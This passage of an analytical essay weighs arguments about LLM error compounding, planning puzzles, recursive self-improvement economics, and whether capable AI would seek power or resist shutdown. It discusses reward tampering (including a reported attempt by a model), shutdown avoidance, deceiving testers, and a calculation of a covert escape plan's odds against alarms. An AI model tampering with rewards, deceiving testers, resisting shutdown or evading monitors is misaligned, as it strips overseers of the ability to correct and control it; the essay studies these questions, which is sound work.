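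With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. If the model, or a program attached to it, catches and repairs 90% of the errors before they do damage, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 37%.

| Steps | 1% error rate, none caught | 90% of errors caught | 99% of errors caught |
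|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

Catching a fixed share of errors delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, which is roughly what LeCun said about training. But a system that can go back and try again does much better. If the 1,000 steps are split into 100 blocks of ten, a 1% error rate per step means that a block comes out right about 90% of the time. If a reliable checker examines each block and the system can attempt it up to four times, the chance that all four attempts fail is about 0.008%, and the chance of finishing all 100 blocks is about 99%. The total work grows by only about a tenth.

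In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) writes that the original formula assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Miranda accepts the algebra but treats the assumptions as something to test, by checking whether models working with a strict verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, succeed at the rate the formula predicts or at the higher rate of a process that can recover from errors. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" when he explained the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

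Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can strengthen or weaken the argument. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error lies in a few tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text does, so long outputs are far more reliable than the formula implies. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that after one mistake, a model bases everything it writes next on a text containing that mistake, which can push it further from a correct answer. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether anything in the task reveals the mistake. A programming agent learns from a failed test that something is wrong, but a model writing a biography may never notice a false date.

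*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that accumulating errors show only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not whether it could form one. On the podcast, LeCun also objected that LLMs "certainly can't plan", because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the question is, and produce their words much as a distracted person answers without thinking. He expected systems that plan their answers to arrive within a few years, but with a very different design from existing LLMs.

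Developers instead kept the token-by-token design and used reinforcement learning to lengthen the models' chains of thought. Each token still takes about the same amount of computation, but the model can produce more of them for a harder problem, so the length of the visible answer no longer determines the total computation. The model can also use the written steps to detect an earlier error. LeCun's description fitted the chatbots of early 2024 better than it fits these models, and the Anthropic experiment on rhyming couplets suggests that it was too strong even for a model without such steps.

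LeCun has largely kept this position as the models have changed. PPC Land reports that he told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". By July 2026 he had left Meta and was building an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered LLMs a dead end at that point. His alternative is a "world model" that learns from video and other sensory data and predicts the results of actions. On the podcast, LeCun argued for it partly by comparing amounts of data. An LLM's training text then came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much.

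In October 2026 LeCun granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said they are weak in dealing with the physical world, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a fully self-driving car. The success in programming and mathematics is hard to reconcile with the formula. Proofs and programs are long, and a single wrong step can ruin them, so if errors just accumulated, they should be among the things LLMs do worst. A computer can check the work in both fields, which suggests that checking is the reason LLMs do well in them.

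LeCun also has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A narrower form of his error argument offers some support for claim A, because some mistakes can't be repaired. If a system trying to escape human control set off an alarm, it could not undo that step, because an engineer would already have seen the alarm. For a covert plan with 1,000 steps that each carry a 1% risk of setting off an alarm, LeCun's formula applies almost as he wrote it and gives a 0.004% chance of success. With only 20 such steps, the chance is 82%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how closely people watch and how quickly they respond, as well as on how often the model errs.

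### The puzzle tests

Researchers at Apple tested planning directly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make harder a little at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue pieces along a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
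- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The main models in this study had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, unlike those in the Darmstadt and Bath studies. They were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini. The researchers compared the first two with versions that answer without long reasoning. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. The models couldn't use tools, so they had to write out the moves themselves.

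On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which varied from model to model, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, most failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the size at which they failed, they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

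Perhaps most strikingly, when the researchers put the full algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the model began to fail at about the same puzzle size as before. Checker Jumping gave the same result. The model seems to have trouble carrying out the steps, not only finding them.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point was that Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that the puzzle is solvable only up to five pairs with a boat for three, and always solvable with a boat for four or more.

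Lawsen's other main point was that the longer solutions did not fit within the models' token limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to 12 discs but not 13. Some models had also stopped early, writing that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. The models wrote it with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics, and also corrected an error in the first version's token estimate.

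In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They kept their conclusion, and part of the criticism does not apply to the remaining data. Models failed at Hanoi with eight discs, which is far below the token limit, as Lawsen also accepts. Their first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, so they were not simply shortening their output to save space. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in very few moves.

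These details are also evidence against a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves for five discs in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it typically went wrong after about four moves. With ten discs it made more than 100 correct moves before going wrong, but with twelve it made fewer than 50. If each move carried the same risk of error, the type of puzzle and the number of discs would matter less. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. This explanation is close to Tayyar Madabushi's view that LLMs extend patterns from their training data.

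Shojaee and colleagues say that letting a model run code would reveal nothing about its reasoning, just as a student who solves an integral with software hasn't shown any grasp of calculus. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data already. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, since a model may have remembered the Hanoi program rather than worked it out. But claim A is about what a system can do, and developers do let agents write and run programs. If a model's weakness is in executing a known procedure hundreds of times without error, a computer can do that part for it. Tools help less when the model has to find a plan that satisfies unfamiliar constraints, so the River Crossing failures remain evidence about the models of early 2025.

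It is harder to judge how much these results imply for later systems. Shojaee and colleagues describe the collapse as a possible "fundamental" barrier, but in their own data reasoning models collapsed on harder problems than ordinary models did, so training had already raised the level of difficulty at which it occurs. They cite Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues' planning tests of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence of significant improvement over earlier models, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite the same tests as evidence of continued failure. Both can be right, because a model can improve at a task and still do it badly. Since then, models have completed much longer programming tasks and mathematical proofs, usually with tools and checkers that Shojaee and colleagues' test excluded.

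An LLM's failure to solve a puzzle about getting three actors across a river is not good evidence that it couldn't outwit a security team. The inference would be good for a person, but as Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves observe, the tasks LLMs fail bear little relation to the ones people find hard. The same model may answer university science questions and fail a problem that a seven-year-old can solve. A puzzle score therefore can't replace a test of the particular abilities a model would need to escape human control.

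## How machine learning that improves itself could speed up

The "automated machine learning" in claim B could mean at least three things: a program that searches for better model designs, a new learning algorithm that would replace LLMs, or LLM agents that do research themselves. Design search is the oldest of these, and it has never led to runaway progress.

### Searching for better designs

In neural architecture search, a program proposes arrangements of a network's layers, trains and tests each one, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Experts supply the layers from existing designs. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much of this human contribution as they could by searching for complete learning algorithms built from 65 mathematical operations of roughly secondary-school level.

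Each candidate is a short program with three parts. "Setup" prepares a small memory, "Predict" produces an answer for an example, and "Learn" adjusts the memory once the program has seen the right answer. The search begins with a population of empty programs, usually between 100 and 1,000, and repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Delete the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and find the one that scores best on a set of small learning tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart.
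3. Copy that program.
4. In nine cases out of ten, change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting a whole part, or altering what one instruction reads or writes. Then add the copy to the population.

Helpful changes spread because programs that contain them tend to win the draws of ten and are copied more often. Real and colleagues ran up to 10,000 of these searches side by side, each testing thousands of programs a second. On some tasks, the search reinvented a simple neural network and the standard method of training one. In tests of telling apart pairs of image types, its best program got 84.1% right, compared with 82.2% for a simple network that people had designed.

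This is impressive for a process that starts from nothing, but the winning program only classifies small pictures. It can't suggest better changes to other programs, so it doesn't improve the next search. People also choose the tasks and the permitted operations, which limits what the search can find. For instance, the programs in AutoML-Zero handled one example at a time, so the search could not discover techniques that work on batches. The computing power needed for architecture search did fall sharply within two years, from hundreds of graphics chips to one for comparable experiments, but Real and colleagues credit improvements to the set of designs being searched, which researchers construct.

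### A successor to LLMs

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* makes the fullest case that the danger would come from a different learning algorithm rather than from LLMs. Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of work might separate that algorithm's first impressive results from superintelligence, because he expects it to develop differently from LLMs. LLMs learn by imitating what people have written, so even a mediocre one is useful, and developers can watch them improve over several years. The algorithm Byrnes has in mind would work things out from its own experience, as he thinks the human brain does, and would look unimpressive beside LLMs until it worked well. By the time it could master a difficult subject without human examples, Byrnes argues, it would need little further work to surpass people. He also expects its training to need far less computing power than that of LLMs, which would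 put it within reach of small groups.

In Byrnes's scenario, the jump comes from the algorithm itself, and human programmers could make it without a feedback loop, though the resulting system might then improve itself further. Most objections to recursive self-improvement therefore don't apply to his argument. Its weakness is that nobody has the algorithm, so nobody can measure how much work it would take to get from a first success to a superhuman system. The example of the brain doesn't show that engineers could go from a poor imitation of it to something better in 30 person-years. Turning the transformer into today's LLMs took far more work than that.

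### LLM agents as researchers

An LLM agent can read papers, propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. AI companies already use agents for part of this work. Unlike the algorithms AutoML-Zero finds, a better LLM is also better at research, so each success can make the next one easier.

LLM agents could also themselves find the successor that Byrnes expects. Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that if chips were scarce, automated researchers might move to a new kind of AI that depends less on large experiments. So a person could accept claim A about current LLMs and still worry about what LLMs might build.

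### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The feedback argument starts from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

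Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines designing better machines may not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Although every machine improves on its designer, none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

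Eth and Davidson use measurable quantities to ask whether better software alone, with no new chips, could keep progress accelerating once AI does all the research. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Even if that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

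### The growth model

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, and let *R* be research effort. Then, for some constant *c*,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

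The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The exponent *a* is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With *a* = 0.6, doubling research effort raises growth by about 52%. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With *b* = 0.5, doubling *A* cuts growth by about 29% if research effort stays the same.

When people do the research, *A* can rise without adding any researchers, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* also doubles the number of automated researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes, with a new constant *k*,

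growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Growth accelerates only if *a* exceeds *b*. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 0.933 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would take 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took a month, *A* would become infinite after about 15 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then, presumably as software approaches physical limits. With *a* = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time has no limit.

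The table gives the time to reach various levels, counted in lengths of the first doubling.

| Improvement in software | *a* = 0.6 (accelerating) | *a* = 0.5 (steady) | *a* = 0.4 (slowing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| About 1 million times | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| About 1 billion times | 13 | 30 | 98 |

The three cases eventually diverge enormously, but the slowing case takes less than twice as long as the accelerating one to reach the first thousandfold improvement. If the first doubling takes a month, the accelerating case takes roughly seven months and the slowing case roughly fourteen. People trying to keep control of such a system might find either pace too fast. Claim B therefore doesn't depend on *a* being greater than *b*, though a true explosion would leave less time to notice a problem and respond.

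Much depends instead on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time for AI software at about six months in early 2025, and guess that full automation might cut it to a month or two. They reason that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. But the first automated researchers might need long and expensive computation to match an expert, so far fewer could work at first. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one such estimate came from asking five employees of AI labs to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the paper's formal presentation for evidence. The worry seems fair, given how wide the range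 is.

### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

AI does not yet do all the research, but the history of human research gives some indication of *a* and *b*. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio, called the returns to software research (*r*), is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the worked example, *r* is 1.2 when *a* = 0.6 and 0.8 when *a* = 0.4.

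Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Other researchers get figures on both sides of 1. The language-model estimate below comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Tadepalli reports the chess estimate from earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

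| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement from several fields | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |

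Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1, and barely so. They also think that work on this question so far has used flawed data and models, so they want experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which a company would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

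Small errors in *r* matter a great deal. Eth and Davidson's example ignores duplicated work and assumes the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the fifth takes less than five days. Published estimates of *r* include values near both 0.7 and 3.

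One reason for pessimism about *r* is that some gains happen only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet, an AI researcher, among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints to prevent an explosion. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

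That last fact alone doesn't settle the matter, because an AI workforce would grow along with the software. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. But they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect training the first fully automated researchers to take far more computation than a person's brain performs as they grow up, which suggests that algorithms could still improve a lot. Neither point shows how quickly returns will fall on the way to the limit.

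### Computing power for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Historical estimates of *r* may therefore overstate researchers' contribution to progress that depended on a growing supply of chips.

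Suppose we change the worked example so that research effort, *R*, depends equally on thinking and experiments and is the square root of their product. If *A* doubles but the number of useful experiments stays the same, *R* rises by only 41%. The effective value of *a* then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, well below *b*, and progress slows.

But the number of experiments may grow, because better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. If their number also doubles whenever *A* doubles, the original result holds again. Eth and Davidson add that automated researchers could catch bugs before a run begins and stop each run as soon as its result is clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

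The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn enough from experiments that use little computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two versions of a model to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the basic version, labour replaced it easily. In the version that accounted for the growing computing needs of experiments as large as the latest models, labour and computing power were strong complements, so more labour achieved little without more chips. The data on wages and computing were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

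Some algorithmic advances also appear to help mostly in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that improvements in pre-training methods have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, a company that stopped adding chips could keep discovering better algorithms but gain less and less from them. This seems a stronger objection than a shortage of experiments, because experiments that needed less compute wouldn't solve it.

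Training also takes time, so a doubling can't take a week if each new generation takes two months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to train faster. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. This would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers might also improve a finished model through shorter post-training or better tools, without retraining it from scratch.

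In practice, companies would probably keep buying chips, and more capable AI would bring in revenue to pay for them. That makes rapid progress more likely than the fixed-hardware calculation suggests, provided companies can build the data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

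### Tasks that stay human

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, this means some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, and AI can do only some of them.

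Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks instantly and people concentrate on the remaining 10%. If every task is indispensable, research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. If progress on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of others, the limit is higher, about 370 times under Tadepalli's central assumption. In both cases, the limit rises only when AI takes over more of the human tasks. But taking over tasks isn't enough, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over new tasks quickly and also to become more efficient at the tasks it already does.

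Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and new tasks. The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table. The return for new tasks is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, based on growth in the length of software task that models can complete half the time. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. This isn't the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion never occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but occurred in 85% of draws when it was in the fastest fifth.

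The high figure for new tasks is open to doubt because it depends on two assumptions: that the time a task takes a skilled person measures how hard it is for AI, and that 96 test tasks, mostly in software, represent AI research as a whole. Choosing a question worth studying may be hard for reasons mostly unrelated to how long it takes. If such tasks are hard to automate, they could slow research even as AI completes increasingly long programming jobs.

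Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over much of that period, engineers at Anthropic came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if their figure were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high.

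This is consistent with Tadepalli's result, which concerns what would happen in the long run if recent trends continued. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The speed-up might not last, however. AI helps most where a computer can check the result, such as making a piece of code run faster. If that code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. And if a model's costs come equally from two processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total still falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call these short-lived speed-ups "growth spurts". They also think AI's progress might accelerate in the narrow skills useful for improving algorithms but be much slower elsewhere. Such a system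 could design its successors very quickly without gaining the broader abilities it would need to take control from people, unless it discovered a better general method of learning.

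## Why a much more capable system might escape human control, and why some doubt it

A system that improved itself very quickly would still be harmless if it did what people wanted, or if they could always switch it off. Claim B therefore needs further steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set these out as six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

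| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI agents that plan strategically and surpass humans in important skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
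| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, a total Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Faster AI research mostly affects whether people can build such agents at all. Most of the dispute is about the two lowest figures, which concern the difficulty of alignment and the spread of a failure to all of humanity. Setting both to 80% and keeping the rest would give a total of 21%, while setting both to 10% would give 0.3%.

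### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a neural network rather than writing a goal into it, so they have to find out afterwards what the resulting system pursues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated goal or reward permits behaviour that nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well throughout training but has learned a different goal, which becomes visible only in new conditions.

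Researchers have seen both in small systems. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

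A more worrying possibility is reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, where tampering is feasible, a system maximises its reward by tampering and then protecting itself from interference. They also report that a leading developer has caught a model trying unsuccessfully to tamper with its reward.

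Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this step furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so produced people who like sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted that from the "training", and they expect a superintelligence's goals to be related to its training in similarly strange ways. The comparison is weaker because developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again, while evolution had no plan for people and never checked its results.

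Thorstad's objection concerns how severe the misalignment would have to be. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept their permanent loss of power in pursuit of its goal. Thorstad thinks that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models, by comparison, have a good grasp of ordinary morality. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

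That is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training on difficult tasks, because a system can describe a rule correctly and still break it. A system that intended to deceive its testers would also give the reassuring answer.

### Why many goals favour staying switched on

A system doesn't need a malicious goal to resist human control. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, a sufficiently capable chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. He argued that it would also try to acquire more computing power to play better. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point about shutdown with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

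Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system kinder.

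Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and remain there. One state is being shut down, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. It picks the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best only one time in four. If staying on kept 99 other states open, shutdown would be best one time in 100.

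The agent in this example has no wish to survive. Staying on usually wins because it leaves more candidates for the best outcome.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming that rewards are drawn independently. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them to the states. For instance, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. The proof also covers environments with chance events and with states that the agent can cycle through. Roughly, if the long-run possibilities after one choice include a copy of those after another, at least as many reassignments favour the first choice as favour the second.

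Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a position as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result the agent could get from there. If rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The position with three states open has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. They apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore the better strategy under most reward functions, including the many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

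### What the theorem leaves out

Real AI systems are not optimal agents with randomly drawn rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

Alexander Turner, the lead author, has since become a sharp critic of this style of argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he objects to predicting what training will produce by counting the possibilities. Training favours some functions enormously over others, so the number of possible functions is a poor guide to which one it will find. For example, one experiment trained a network on only 992 of the 100 million pairs of numbers in four-digit addition. Almost every function that fits those 992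 answers gives wrong sums for the rest, so a simple count predicts that the network will fail on new problems, yet networks do learn to add. Turner names the power-seeking papers as examples of irrelevant counting.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that the old lady was lucky to avoid one.

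Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as different ways of counting sheep. With 97 of these states and the same three alternatives, the random draw favours Dreamland 97 times in 100. A defender could answer that an intelligent agent would value the sheep-counting states alike and treat them as one. That seems right, but then we can't learn much about ordinary shutdown by counting states either.

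Later theorems drop some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This is closer to real training, but whether an agent avoids shutdown still depends on which of those goals training tends to produce, and nobody knows that for large models.

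Turner's criticism is also limited to models that learn mainly from text, with light training on human feedback afterwards. Turner expressly set aside training meant to produce autonomous agents. In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter asked about training powerful models for a very long time on rewards for results, until they pursued outcomes in many kinds of situation. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", but said it wasn't obvious that it would end in disaster by default. Developers have moved toward such training since 2024, and claim B concerns systems that go further in that direction.

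In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that this idea often fails to predict what an agent will do. For example, money and political office are both kinds of power, and one can't say which an agent would choose without knowing its goals. The idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, good behaviour by a weak system is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave, because the weak system never had a good chance of gaining that much power.

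Thorstad would still object that finding something useful isn't the same as pursuing it at any cost. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught. So the theorems don't settle the main question, which depends on the evidence about training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example at the time.

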